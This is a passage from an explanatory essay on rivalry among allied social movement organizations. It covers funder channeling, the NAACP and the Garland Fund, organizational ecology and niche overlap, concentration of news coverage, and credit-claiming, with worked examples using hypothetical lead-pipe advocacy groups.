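The closest thing to a comparison is between two charities in Goma. The Belgian section of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, refused to bid for new contracts there and campaigned against the militants' presence in the camps. Cooley and Ron regard this as support for their view, because the charity protested only by leaving the contract system. But the episode also counts somewhat against their view. Refugee Help faced the same market and could have made the same choice, so something about the two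 charities themselves must have mattered. Heiss and Johnson (2016), reviewing later books on international NGOs, likewise argue that what these organizations do depends not only on the funding environment but also on their internal traits, such as management structure and staff ideology, and their dealings with other actors.

### Do funders steer movements?

After the Bosnian war ended in 1995, donors became more interested in reconstruction than in psychological trauma. Local groups that had been counseling war victims moved into building projects, though they had no particular expertise in construction. Scholars of social movements have long debated whether foundations redirect protest movements in this way.

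The best-known argument comes from Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, who in 1986 compared newspaper records of Black protest in the United States with data on grants. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarizes their findings. Outside money followed protest, which contradicts the claim that professional organizations and their patrons started the movement. The money went mainly to moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, once disruption had subsided. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that grants "channeled" the movement in a more moderate direction.

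Funders can channel a movement without any leader giving in to them. If foundations pay for the Pipe Law Centre's lawyers and not for the Copper Brigade's blockades, the lead-pipe movement will come to consist more of lawyers, even if nobody in it changes their mind. Jenkins and Eckert also found evidence against the idea that funders simply controlled the movement they studied. Some grants went to known militants, apparently to support them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its Black Power agenda.

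Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, makes a stronger accusation, that private funders use their money to influence the decisions of civil rights organizations. She calls this "movement capture" and expects it mostly when an organization is young or short of money and has few other funders. Her case is the NAACP, which focused mainly on lynching and mob violence in its first two decades. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. Foundations were supporting the more cautious National Urban League, but none had given to the NAACP until 1922, when the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund, gave $2,500 to the NAACP's anti-lynching campaign.

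Charles Garland, who had given the Garland Fund his inheritance, told its directors not to control the groups they supported. But in May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that they or their committees sponsored. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the fund's only Black director, had earlier recommended that it put anti-lynching work first. A committee he sat on instead proposed a plan of about $300,000, in which the smallest item was $10,000 for anti-lynching work. In 1930 the directors voted six to five to approve a plan that offered the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing. The approved plan no longer included a campaign against racial violence.

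Francis relies heavily on letters from the negotiations. Morris Ernst of the Garland Fund scolded Walter White of the NAACP for being slow to send cost estimates. White eventually sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested," adding that he had "no pride of authorship." Francis also categorized the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence was the leading subject every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply.

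Other historians, including Richard Kluger and Mark Tushnet, describe the school campaign as a strategic choice or a joint effort, and trace its origins partly to a study of school funding that W. E. B. Du Bois did for the NAACP's magazine, *The Crisis*. Francis replies that the Garland Fund had paid for that study too, and that by 1930 Du Bois was losing influence and moving away from education. Du Bois complained that the Garland Fund had deliberately excluded *The Crisis* from the new grant.

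The letters are good evidence that the Garland Fund set the terms of the grant, but weaker evidence that the NAACP would otherwise have kept its focus on fighting lynching. The minutes can't settle this, because a board with a large education grant has more education business to discuss, whatever its members would prefer. The Depression also drastically reduced the promised $100,000. By 1934 the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, had a budget of only $10,000, and the decision to concentrate on schools alone was his. The Fund's money may have started the NAACP on this course, but it is harder to believe that so small a sum kept it there for the twenty years before *Brown*. Lawyers who had already won school cases had their own reasons to bring more.

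Foundation money can also protect a movement. According to *Organizational Issues*, Suzanne Staggenborg's research on pro-choice groups found that paid, formally organized staff kept organizations stable in unfavorable conditions and made coalitions easier. Such staff also moved the groups towards more conventional tactics, so the same grants may both protect a movement and channel it.

### The New York tenants' movement

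The quarrels among New York tenants' groups led Zald and McCarthy to expect that publicly known grants increase conflict, so the case illustrates their hypothesis but cannot test it. It also does not separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the money, since the groups might have quarreled just as much if only the recipients had known the amounts. A test would compare groups whose funders announced their grants with similar groups whose funders did not.

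Public grants may lead to open attacks mainly when the losers see little chance of winning the next grant. In the camps at Goma, aid groups covered water pumps and T-shirts with their logos, so it was clear who was working there. Cooley and Ron describe groups that lobbied to take over one another's contracts and avoided trouble with the UN refugee agency, but they don't describe losers publicly denouncing winners. The next round of contracts was only months away, and a group known for making trouble might have been passed over.

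### What funders and grantees can do about it

The most common response to harmful competition among aid organizations has been to ask them to coordinate. The UN has repeatedly created agencies for this purpose. In 1996, the 240 international NGOs in Bosnia required about thirty coordination meetings a week. Cooley and Ron think such efforts keep disappointing because the participants still bid against each other for the same contracts.

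Cooley and Ron propose changing the contracts instead. Donors could make them longer, or give reputable organizations money that is not tied to any one project. The League could then report that families had stopped using its filters and spend the rest of the grant on something better. Cooley and Ron based the proposal on their three cases and did not test it. Longer contracts would also make it harder for donors to drop a group that is doing poor work.

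A long-term commitment protects a grantee only if the funder can keep it. The Garland Fund could not keep its commitments when its investments collapsed in the Depression, and in 2025 the American government closed USAID. *The End of the Age of NGOs* (2025) lists USAID among several sources of NGO income that have begun to decline.

Organizations can protect themselves by finding money that rivals do not compete for. Catholic Relief Services could often refuse government or UN contracts for projects it considered misguided, because it also had money from Catholic dioceses in Europe and the United States. This is the most encouraging example in Cooley and Ron's article, but its source is an interview with one of the charity's senior staff. Zald and McCarthy similarly thought that churches attached the fewest restrictions of any institutional funder. They thought foundations were more cautious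 because Congress was watching them.

Funders can also accept joint applications or combine their money in a pooled fund, as donors to the main civil rights organizations did in 1963. A joint application gives the League and Safe Taps a reason to share their data, since neither can use the data to outbid the other. It does not restrain groups outside the partnership, and in Goma there were nearly always other such groups. A pooled fund can include more of the rivals, but they still have to agree on how to divide the money.

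## How crowding leads organizations to specialize

Catholic Relief Services could turn down bad contracts because it had money that its rivals were not seeking. Few organizations have the backing of dioceses, but any organization can look for a niche, a combination of supporters, issues and tactics that can sustain it. Zald and McCarthy expected newcomers to a crowded industry to look for niches. Sociologists later tested the idea with tools from organizational ecology, which studies populations of organizations somewhat as biologists study populations of animals.

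### How a population of organizations grows

The founder of the first national group against lead pipes has to explain to donors, reporters and officials what such a group is for. Once twenty-nine of these groups exist, a new founder can skip that explanation but has to find donors the others have missed.

Organizational ecologists call this pattern density dependence, where density means the number of organizations of a given kind. Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the theory in *Organizational Ecology* (1989). As the number rises, that kind of organization becomes more legitimate, which here means that people see it as the natural way to pursue some purpose, whether or not they approve of it. Legitimacy rises quickly at first and then levels off, while competition rises slowly at first and then accelerates. New organizations should therefore appear more and more often until the field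 reaches a certain size, and less often after that.

If *N* organizations already exist, the founding rate is proportional to

exp(*β*₁*N* + *β*₂*N*²)

where *β*₁ is positive and *β*₂ is negative. The rate peaks when *N* equals −*β*₁/(2*β*₂). With *β*₁ = 0.04 and *β*₂ = −0.0002, the peak comes at 100 organizations. If founders start one group every two years in an empty field, they will start about 2.2 a year when 50 groups exist, 3.7 a year at 100 and 2.2 again at 150. At 200 they are back to one every two years. The population can keep growing well past 100, because it shrinks only when more groups close than open.

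*Interorganizational Influences on the Founding of African American Organizations, 1955-1985* (Minkoff, 1995) reports that researchers have found this curve among trade unions, newspapers, semiconductor firms and breweries. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) had already treated density as part of the main approach to explaining why organizations appear when they do. The model's weakness is that researchers infer both legitimacy and competition from a count of organizations, without measuring what anyone thought of them. Foundings could also rise and fall because of other changes in the same years, such as in grants from foundations.

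### Women's and minority organizations

The American sociologist Debra Minkoff applied the theory to movements. She used a directory, the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, to compile records for 1955 to 1985 on 878 national women's, African American, Asian American and Hispanic American organizations. She argued that advocacy, which presses institutions to change through ordinary channels, had replaced services such as job training and scholarships as the dominant form.

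Minkoff's 1995 article covers 214 of the African American organizations. Of these, 43 provided only services, 156 did advocacy (half of them also provided services) and 15 were protest groups. She related the number of new groups in each of 31 years to the number of each kind active the year before.

The advocacy groups come closest to the predicted curve, but the fit depends on which other groups the model counts. In a model that also counts protest groups, a larger number of advocacy groups was associated with more new ones until there were about 43, around 1968 or 1969, and with fewer after that. A larger number was associated with fewer new ones from the start when the model counted service groups instead.

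Groups of one kind also affected the founding of other kinds. When there were more service groups, more advocacy groups were founded, at least until the early 1980s. Minkoff interprets this to mean that older service organizations, such as the National Urban League, helped groups with more confrontational methods by establishing that Black Americans could pursue collective action through national associations. By contrast, each additional protest group reduced the founding rate of advocacy groups by about 35 percent, perhaps because the two kinds competed for the same members and sponsors.

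McCarthy and Zald had thought that the most similar organizations compete hardest. In Minkoff's simpler models, service groups encouraged the founding of more service groups while advocacy groups discouraged it, so she suggested that groups compete with those using different strategies rather than with those using the same one. That pattern disappeared when she controlled for funding and education. The data are also thin, with only thirty-one yearly observations and fifteen protest groups, and the directory tends to miss small, short-lived and radical groups. The number of advocacy groups rose almost in step with Black college attendance (the correlation was 0.93), so their effects are hard to separate. There is firmer evidence that founders started more advocacy and service groups when foundations and companies gave more money.

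The organizations of one movement may also create opportunities for another. In *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, Minkoff (1997) argued that protest spreads partly because the number of organizations grows, not only because successful protests set an example. She examined how the growth of civil rights organizations affected feminist protest and organizing.

### Measuring overlap

A count of organizations treats them all as equal competitors. Ecologists refine the count by measuring niche overlap, the degree to which two organizations depend on the same resources. Suppose a new group called Clean Water Now joins Safe Taps and the Copper Brigade, and the three divide their work as follows.

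| | Lobbying | Litigation | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Safe Taps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B: Clean Water Now | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C: Copper Brigade | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

To find how far B overlaps A, multiply their shares tactic by tactic, add the results and divide by the sum of A's squared shares:

overlap of B with A = Σ*p*ₐ*p*_b / Σ*p*ₐ² = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 0.82

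The same calculation for the Brigade gives 0.08/0.68, or about 0.12. An exact copy of Safe Taps would score 1, so by this measure Clean Water Now competes with Safe Taps about four-fifths as much as an exact copy would, and the Brigade competes about an eighth as much.

Overlap can differ in each direction. For Clean Water Now, the sum of squared shares is only 0.52, so Safe Taps overlaps it by about 1.08. Safe Taps competes slightly more with the newcomer than a second Clean Water Now would, because it puts even more of its effort into lobbying, which is also the newcomer's main work.

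Clean Water Now can reduce the pressure by specializing. If it moves to 20 percent lobbying and 80 percent litigation, its overlap with Safe Taps falls from 0.82 to 0.47. But its overlap with the Pipe Law Centre, which only litigates, rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

Tactics are only one part of a niche. Two groups of litigators may hardly compete if they have separate donors, while Safe Taps and the Brigade, with a tactical overlap of only 0.12, may still fight bitterly over the same audience. A researcher who uses shares of supporters or issues in the formula instead of tactics may get quite a different result.

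### Why large organizations leave room for small ones

A small organization is at risk if it overlaps heavily with a large one that can outspend it. Yet many small organizations survive alongside much larger ones. Glenn Carroll offered an explanation, which he called resource partitioning, in a 1985 study of American newspapers.

*Resource partitioning revisited* (Reis, Negro and colleagues, 2012) sets out the theory's assumptions. People's tastes vary, but many cluster around a center. Large organizations do best there, because costs such as research and advertising don't rise much with the number of people reached. But no organization can please everyone. A newspaper that adds pages for immigrants who don't read English has to print and deliver those pages to all its other readers too. Drinkers who like small-batch beer may refuse anything from a mass producer.

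The generalists compete for the center, drive out some of the medium-sized organizations near it and grow. They neglect people at the edges, whose support can sustain small specialists. Small organizations can therefore do well in a field that a few large ones dominate.

Suppose Safe Taps and another large national group both want the support of suburban homeowners. They send mail to the same streets and make similar moderate demands. Neither has much to offer tenants whose landlords refuse to replace the pipes, so a small tenants' water group can recruit those tenants. Safe Taps could start its own tenants' campaign, but it might lose donors who are landlords, much as the ACLU lost new members over Skokie.

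Reis and colleagues tested the theory on Italian television between 1992 and 2003. Italy had six national broadcasters, dozens of consortia of local stations and hundreds of purely local ones. The number and market concentration of the national broadcasters stayed fairly stable, but the overlap in their programs varied a good deal. When the overlap increased, smaller stations failed less often. Stations in the consortia, which were closer to the mainstream, benefited more than the purely local ones.

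If movements work the same way, two large groups that grow more alike will mainly help organizations just outside the mainstream and do less for those at the far edge. But movements may differ, because television viewers can switch channels easily and few of them choose a station out of conviction.

### Peace, women's and environmental organizations

Soule and King applied the theory to social movements in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*. They studied peace, women's and environmental organizations active in New York State. They identified these organizations by their participation in protests that *The New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1986, whereas Minkoff had used a directory. They classified each organization by how narrow its tactics and goals were, and examined how specialization affected its survival.

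They measured each industry's concentration with a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the organizations' shares. The index is 0.25 for four equal organizations (4 × 0.25²) and 0.52 if one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each.

Organizations that faced more competition had more specialized tactics and goals. Industry concentration also led to specialization, but only among less established organizations. This fits the idea that well-known groups can keep a broad range while newcomers have to take niches at the margins. Specialized organizations were less likely to survive, except when the industry was highly concentrated.

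The finding on survival suggests that specialization does not protect an organization. A group that only litigates has little left to do if judges start dismissing its cases, whereas Safe Taps can move its staff from the courts to the legislature. A newcomer may still specialize because it has no better choice, since a small copy of Safe Taps might close even sooner. Its founders may also care about one tactic or issue and accept the risk. According to the theory, that risk is smaller in a concentrated industry because the dominant groups do not compete for the niches.

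Some of the higher risk of closing that Soule and King find among specialized groups could come from their being small. A small group that reached the newspaper once, for one march, may look specialized whatever else it did, and small groups tend to close sooner anyway. The sample also leaves out groups that only lobbied or litigated, which are often the specialists in question.

Still, a movement and its specialists can have different interests. The lead-pipe movement may gain from having lawyers, lobbyists and blockaders, because officials who can ignore one may be unable to ignore another. Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, point out that sociologists often assert such benefits but rarely test them. If the benefits are real, the specialists bear much of the risk of providing them. A funder that wants a varied movement may have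 to support some specialists through bad years, and should not assume that a specialist closed because its work was poor.

### Specialists in Chicago

For her study of niche activism, Levitsky interviewed 31 founders and leaders of 15 gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organizations in Chicago in 2000. Some of the organizations litigated and lobbied, some protested, some provided services and some worked on culture, for instance by challenging prejudice in schools. She asked the interviewees what they thought of one another's work and whom they had worked with in the previous year.

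Nearly all of them mentioned infighting. Rick Garcia of Equality Illinois, a lobbying group, mocked organizations that had a "thousand-year plan for peace and harmony on earth." But he thought that counseling people whose parents had rejected them was well worth doing, even though it changed no laws. Others criticized an organization's priorities but insisted that the movement needed its skills. They saw the movement as a division of labor, and Levitsky argues that this helped them think of themselves as "we."

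Garcia described how the division of labor could work. When county board members privately told conservatives one thing and gay organizations another, his group tipped off the protest group Queer Nation, whose members disrupted a board meeting by throwing waffles. Garcia sat in the meeting in a suit and shrugged. By his account, the board's president then called him in to ask how they could move forward.

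Activists of color still complained under this arrangement that the big advocacy organizations cared more about gay marriage and gays in the military than about racial discrimination or affirmative action. But they valued the lawyers. A leader of Chicago Black Lesbians and Gays felt "forever indebted" to Lambda Legal, a litigation group, for suing so that its constituents could march in one of the country's largest African American parades.

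Levitsky also found that organizations of the same type cooperated most, which a simple reading of niche overlap would not predict. Lawyers from Lambda Legal, the ACLU of Illinois and the AIDS Legal Council consulted one another on briefs, sat together on the board of a foundation and met twice a year to coordinate national strategy, though they arguably wanted the same donors. Ingram and Yue (2008), in *Structure, Affect and Identity as Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation*, argue more generally that the structure that defines competitors can also identify cooperators. A high overlap score is therefore better evidence that two groups could hurt each other than that they will.

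Leaders have reasons to sound generous in an interview, but these leaders also criticized their rivals harshly, which makes their praise believable. A more serious problem is that Levitsky chose organizations already well known for a particular approach, so the study can't be used to estimate how many specialists failed before reaching that point. She also expects Chicago to be a favorable case because its activists belonged to a community that existed apart from any organization, while environmental or animal rights activists may identify more with their own group and its tactics.

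### Issue niches and the pull towards imitation

Political scientists found a similar pattern among lobbying organizations. William Browne, who studied American agricultural policy, argued in 1990 that groups avoid fighting one another by claiming narrow issues. A group that speaks for only one crop can become known to officials as the authority on it, and seldom has to fight other farm groups over the issues they have claimed. Levitsky places Browne among scholars who see specialization mainly as a way for organizations to avoid conflict and survive. Virginia Gray and David Lowery, who studied lobbying organizations in the American states, put more emphasis on competition among similar groups for members and money. The difference matters for Safe Taps, which may be the only group that lobbies on school pipes and still lose members to a group that lobbies on household pipes, if the same parents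 pay dues to both.

Organizations also face strong pressure to become alike, a process that the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called isomorphism in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). A foundation may require every grantee to have a board and audited accounts. Leaders who don't know what works may copy a group that seems successful, and professional staff carry the same habits from one employer to the next.

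Density dependence itself puts some pressure on organizations to become alike, because founders can more easily adopt a familiar form. In Minkoff's data, organizations that combined advocacy with services were almost unknown in the 1950s and common by the 1980s. She worried that competition between strategies might reduce the variety of organizations available to Black Americans. Soule and King's results on specialization would suggest the opposite. Both could be true if groups copy a dominant form and then specialize within it.

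*Sector-Level Dynamics and Collective Action in the United States, 1965-1975* (2009) found strong support for both ecological and institutional explanations of how much movement organizations engaged in collective action. An organization may therefore have to be similar enough to the others for donors to recognize it, but different enough to give them a reason to support it too. Safe Taps and Clean Water Now could have identical boards, newsletters and membership forms, while one deals with schools and the other with homes.

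## Which organizations get news coverage

A donor who likes both Safe Taps and Clean Water Now can give to both, but a reporter with 600 words for a story on lead pipes will probably quote only one. If she quotes Safe Taps, her readers may never learn that Clean Water Now exists.

Amenta, Caren and Tierney observe that movements want news coverage mainly for its effects. Coverage carries their message to the public, attracts the attention of officials and can make an organization look legitimate. It also helps an organization find members and money, so even groups that agree completely on an issue have reason to want coverage for themselves.

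### Why reporters keep calling the same groups

Newspaper space and reporters' time are limited. Editors assign reporters to beats such as city hall, where they get to know people who can give them usable information before a deadline. Reporters also prefer sources with official authority, which few movement organizations have. A group can partly make up for lacking that authority by doing some of the reporter's work, such as supplying figures that nobody else has. Communication researchers call this help an information subsidy.

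In *Institutionalized Pluralism*, Grossmann (2006) studied 1,710 organizations with Washington offices that claimed to speak for part of the public, such as an ethnic group, an occupation or people who share a view on an issue. He argues that some of them become taken-for-granted spokespersons. American officials feel obliged to hear many points of view, and the simplest way to hear from environmentalists is to call the organization that everyone treats as their voice. Reporters can take the same shortcut. This makes coverage harder to share than donations, because even a cause that supports fifty organizations can have only a few usual spokespersons.

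### How much goes to the top

In *All the Movements Fit to Print*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2009) searched twentieth-century *New York Times* articles for mentions of 1,247 national movement organizations and found 298,359. The AFL-CIO and the two union federations that merged to form it had 14 percent of the mentions, and the top five organizations had 28 percent. The top thirty, 2.4 percent of the organizations, had 59 percent, and three hundred organizations were never mentioned.

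For rivalry among allies, the more relevant figure is how much of a movement's coverage goes to its best-known organization. The totals reported by Amenta and colleagues imply these approximate shares:

| Movement | Organizations | Most covered | Its share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties | 6 | ACLU | 96% |
| Animal protection | 26 | American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals | 72% |
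| Abortion and reproductive rights | 27 | Planned Parenthood | 67% |
| African American civil rights | 62 | NAACP | 43% |
| Women's rights | 124 | League of Women Voters | 42% |
| Environment | 132 | Sierra Club | 21% |

The two highest shares are somewhat misleading. The ACLU had few competitors in its category. The animal protection society has its headquarters in New York, and much of its coverage was probably local news, since the *Times* mentioned it fourteen times as often as *The Washington Post* did. But even among 132 environmental organizations, one received a fifth of the mentions.

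Human rights coverage is also highly concentrated. Stecuła and Thrall's *New media, old problems in human rights* (2014) summarizes their study of 257 international groups from 2010 to 2012. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Oxfam received half of all the news coverage, and the top 26 groups received 91 percent. According to The Journalist's Resource, a quarter of the groups appeared in no stories during those three years.

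*More Bang for the Buck*, a study of domestic groups that monitor elections, measured national press coverage of 950 groups in 98 countries, from two months before an election to two months after it. Seventy-one percent of the groups received no mention in the sampled newspapers, while 1.5 percent appeared in more than one in twenty stories about their country's election. The article cites Trevor Thrall, who found a similar skew among interest groups in 2006 and concluded that the power of outsiders to gain influence through the press was largely a myth.

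Local newspapers seem to cover a slightly larger share of groups. In *Making the News*, Andrews and Caren (2010) surveyed the leaders of 187 environmental groups in North Carolina and collected every news story, editorial and opinion article that 11 daily newspapers published about the groups in 2004 and 2005. They found 2,095 articles, but 41 percent of the groups received no coverage. The comparison with the election monitors is rough, since a group has more chances to appear in two years than in four months.

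### How coverage brings more coverage

Coverage can become concentrated even among equally good organizations. Suppose reporters have mentioned Safe Taps and Clean Water Now once each, and every new story mentions one of them, with odds equal to its share of past mentions. The first new story is equally likely to mention either group. If it mentions Safe Taps, the next story has a two-thirds chance of mentioning Safe Taps too. After many stories the shares settle, but every possible split is equally likely. Half the time, one group ends up with more than three-quarters of the coverage, only because of early luck. This is a standard result in probability, known as Pólya's urn, and not a finding about newspapers.

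Groups that have been in the news may find it easier to get covered again. A reporter who has called a group once has its number, and coverage attracts donors whose money can pay for a press officer. Andrews and Caren surveyed group leaders in 2002 and 2003. Groups whose leaders reported more coverage in the previous year also received more in 2004 and 2005, after adjusting for size, tactics and issues. But a lasting advantage that the survey didn't measure, such as a gifted spokesperson, would produce the same pattern.

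When *More Bang for the Buck* also accounted for past coverage, a group's budget, staff and volunteers no longer predicted how much coverage it received. The article concludes that good media work can substitute for money. That may be too hopeful, because money could have helped groups get the earlier coverage that now brings in more. The sample for this part was also small because most groups did not answer the survey. The analysis of domestic newspapers included about 190 groups.

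### What wins a mention

When measuring coverage, Andrews and Caren gave extra weight to articles that were long, had photographs, appeared on the front page or named the group in the headline or opening paragraph. Other characteristics being equal, a group that had taken part in a demonstration received about 2.7 times as much coverage as one that had not. A group with twice the staff of another received roughly 60 percent more coverage. Groups with 400 to 3,199 members received nearly ten times as much coverage as groups with fewer than 30, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from two to forty.

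More confrontational groups, by contrast, received less coverage. Leaders rated their group's strategy on a five-point scale that covered lawsuits, boycotts, disruptive action and indifference to looking moderate. Each additional point toward confrontation was associated with 38 percent less coverage.

This seems to contradict Amenta and colleagues, who found that disruption helps to explain which movements appear in the *Times* at least once a day. They checked each year of a movement's life for three conditions: disruptive or illegal action, at least thirty active organizations, and a national policy in the movement's favor that a government agency enforced. Movements received daily coverage in 89 of the 102 years in which they met all three conditions, but in only 12 of the 55 years in which they met the other two without disruption. The labor movement accounts for 65 of the 89 years,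 so the result depends heavily on one unusually large movement.

The two findings about disruption can both be true because Amenta and colleagues counted a whole movement as disruptive if any organization in it was. The Copper Brigade's blockade may put lead pipes on the front page, and the reporter may then call Safe Taps for a comment. In that case the Brigade makes the issue newsworthy and a rival gets much of the attention. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the findings may instead differ because national and local newspapers choose to cover different things.

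Amenta and colleagues also found that what attracts coverage can change as a movement ages. Coverage of labor organizations rose and fell with strikes between 1930 and 1947 (a correlation of 0.81), but after 1954 it followed the share of workers who belonged to unions (0.80). Coverage of the main civil rights organizations likewise stayed fairly high long after protests had become rare.

In Washington, the size of an organization's political staff matters most for coverage. Grossmann counted mentions from 1995 to 2004 in *The Washington Post* and six specialist publications that political insiders read, such as *Roll Call*. Each additional staff member who worked on politics multiplied an organization's expected mentions by 1.23, so five more would nearly triple them. A reputation as a think tank multiplied mentions by 3.85, and having state or local chapters multiplied them by more than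 1.5. Hiring outside lobbyists did not help. However, Grossmann took the staff numbers from a 2004 directory, the last year of his count, so some organizations may have hired more people because they were already prominent.

Studies disagree about whether a group that wants coverage should specialize. Grossmann found that organizations with broader agendas were mentioned more often, while *More Bang for the Buck* found that groups focused narrowly on elections did better in the domestic press. A reporter covering an election probably wants an expert on elections, whereas a reporter covering Congress may prefer an organization that can comment on whatever bill comes up next. So the best strategy for Safe Taps may depend on which reporters it wants to reach.

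It is also unclear how directly allies compete for space. Andrews and Caren found no sign that groups in counties with more environmental organizations received less coverage, but their test was fairly weak because most of the newspapers circulated in several counties. Amenta and colleagues found that coverage of women's rights and abortion rights organizations rose almost in step with the number of organizations between 1955 and 1986, though a few organizations received most of it. A new group may help its movement get more coverage while reducing its closest rival's share.

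### When a mention helps

The Ku Klux Klan was the fifth most mentioned organization in the *Times* study, with 8,067 mentions. Clearly, frequent mentions do not imply approval.

Andrews and Caren distinguish attention from two better outcomes, standing and preferred framing, which they take from William Gamson and Gadi Wolfsfeld. An organization has standing when reporters treat it as a voice worth hearing, for example by quoting it as an expert. It achieves its preferred framing when its message reaches readers undistorted. If a newspaper reports that police removed the Copper Brigade from a waterworks, the Brigade has attention. If the story also quotes its leader on how lead harms children, the Brigade has some standing, and if the story presents the pipes as an emergency, it has its preferred framing.

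Most of the numbers above measure only attention. Gamson and Wolfsfeld expected money, professional staff and planning to improve standing and framing too, which would give large organizations a second advantage. Andrews and Caren cite this expectation but did not test it, and they acknowledge that their score would count even a story that ridicules a group. Stoddart et al. (2013) note that researchers also rarely ask activists how they view their own media work.

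For her book *Soundbitten* (2011), the sociologist Sarah Sobieraj studied activist groups that tried to attract reporters around American presidential campaigns. The groups trained spokespeople and staged eye-catching events, but most received little coverage, and the stories that did appear were often about the spectacle rather than the issue. Reporters wanted activists to seem spontaneous and sincere, so media training could count against them.

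Sobieraj's account is hard to reconcile with *More Bang for the Buck*, where effort put into media work was the strongest predictor of coverage. The election monitors, though, offered facts about a subject that reporters were already covering. Some ran "situation rooms" on election day with regular briefings and internet access for journalists. The activists Sobieraj studied often tried to interest campaign reporters in other subjects. In North Carolina, groups that contacted reporters more often did receive more coverage, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Andrews and Caren adjusted for size, other tactics and issues.

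In an article by Ruvinsky, Andrews advises new groups to find out where reporters already go, such as city council meetings, and make their work relevant there. A group may have more influence on the coverage of subjects that few reporters write about. According to The Journalist's Resource, human rights groups appeared in 7.8 percent of stories on the five least covered topics in the study, but in only 0.9 percent of stories on the five most heavily covered.

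### Did social media level the field?

As of 2012, social media had not weakened the advantage of famous human rights groups, as many people had hoped it would by letting small groups reach the public without reporters. Stecuła and Thrall found that the top tenth of the groups had 92 percent of the Twitter followers, 90 percent of the YouTube views and 81 percent of the Facebook likes. The less visible half received about as much attention as an average individual user. Groups rarely attracted much notice, online or in the news, until their budgets reached about $10 million a year.

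Small groups do sometimes reach a large audience. In 2012 Invisible Children released a video about the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony that drew almost 100 million views. The far better known Human Rights Watch had made its own video about Kony in 2010, which had only 60,000 views after four years. Stecuła and Thrall consider the Kony campaign an exception, but it shows that fame and money did not guarantee an audience.

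These figures are too old to settle the question for the 2020s. Follower counts were a reasonable measure of reach when people mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. TikTok and similar apps recommend videos from strangers, which may give unknown groups a better chance of being seen. Or it may only produce a few more viral hits like the Kony video, while total views per organization stay as unequal as before. A good test would compare views over several years for all the organizations in a movement, including those whose videos went unwatched.

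### Are quarrels between allies newsworthy?

Journalists look for conflict, but there is little evidence that public quarrels help movement organizations get into the news. Andrews and Caren cite research by Pamela Oliver and Daniel Myers in Madison, Wisconsin, which found that newspapers were more likely to report public events that involved conflict. But that research covered events such as rallies, not disputes between organizations on the same side. The large studies of movement organizations counted news mentions without separating stories about infighting from the rest.

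Newspapers covered the dispute over the initials "NAACP," but both organizations were already well known. Quarrels that newspapers didn't report are also hard to find later, so feuds may seem more newsworthy than they are.

If quarrels do attract reporters, the less known group has more to gain. Suppose the little-known Clean Water Now accuses the well-known Safe Taps of betraying families with lead pipes. A reporter who would never have called Clean Water Now has a reason to name it, because her readers recognize Safe Taps. Safe Taps would have been in the newspaper anyway, and if it replies, it gives her a second story about Clean Water Now.

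## Claiming credit for shared victories

Suppose the legislature passes a law to replace every lead pipe in the country, and Safe Taps, the Parents' Water League and the Pipe Law Centre each write to their supporters claiming credit. A donor who receives all three letters can't check their claims. She did not see the meetings and drafts that came before the law, and nobody can rerun the year without Safe Taps to find out whether it would have passed anyway.

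A donor deciding where to send her next check has to rely on an organization's reputation for winning because she lacks proof that its work has any effect. Three groups that worked for the same new law can all benefit from it, but they may have to compete for her money.

### Why organizations guard their records

In 1974, the American political scientist David Mayhew described a similar problem among members of Congress. Members want to be re-elected, but voters can't see who was responsible for a law. He defined credit-claiming as acting so that people believe one is personally responsible for something desirable that the government did (quoted in Bitzer 2021). One member among 535 can't plausibly claim credit for a major tax law, so Mayhew expected members to favor small local benefits, such as a bridge, because voters might believe they were responsible for those.

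Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood found in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (2012) that the credit constituents gave legislators for local spending depended on the legislators' messages as well as the money. The number of messages mattered more than the amounts of money mentioned in them. But *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), which used large surveys of constituents, found no effect of legislators' claims on approval. It estimates that only 1 to 5 percent of constituents subscribe to their legislator's newsletter or follow the legislator on social media.

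Claims may therefore persuade the people who read them, but few people do. A movement organization is better placed than a legislator to reach readers, because its members have asked for its mail. Those members may still misjudge how effective the organization is. *Credit Claiming* (2025) cites a survey by Butler and colleagues in which legislators' measured effectiveness had essentially no correlation with how effective their constituents thought they were.

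Guarding its record of victories can also help an organization keep its members. James Q. Wilson argues in *Political Organizations* (1974) that members stay for material benefits, for company and status, or for the sense of serving a purpose. If the League's parents pay dues to feel that they are getting lead out of the water, they have less reason to renew when a victory seems to belong to Safe Taps. Wilson thought that organizations therefore seek autonomy, by which he meant a cause, task or membership that no rival shares. A narrow niche helps an organization because others cannot easily claim its victories.

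### How to divide one law among three groups

A common test of a group's claim to credit is whether the law would have failed without that group. Suppose the law needed all three. The Pipe Law Centre wrote a draft that could survive a court challenge, Safe Taps won over the committee's chair, and the League's parents persuaded wavering legislators. Each group can truthfully say that the law would have failed without it. But if a donor concludes that each group therefore deserves all the credit, the total comes to 300 percent.

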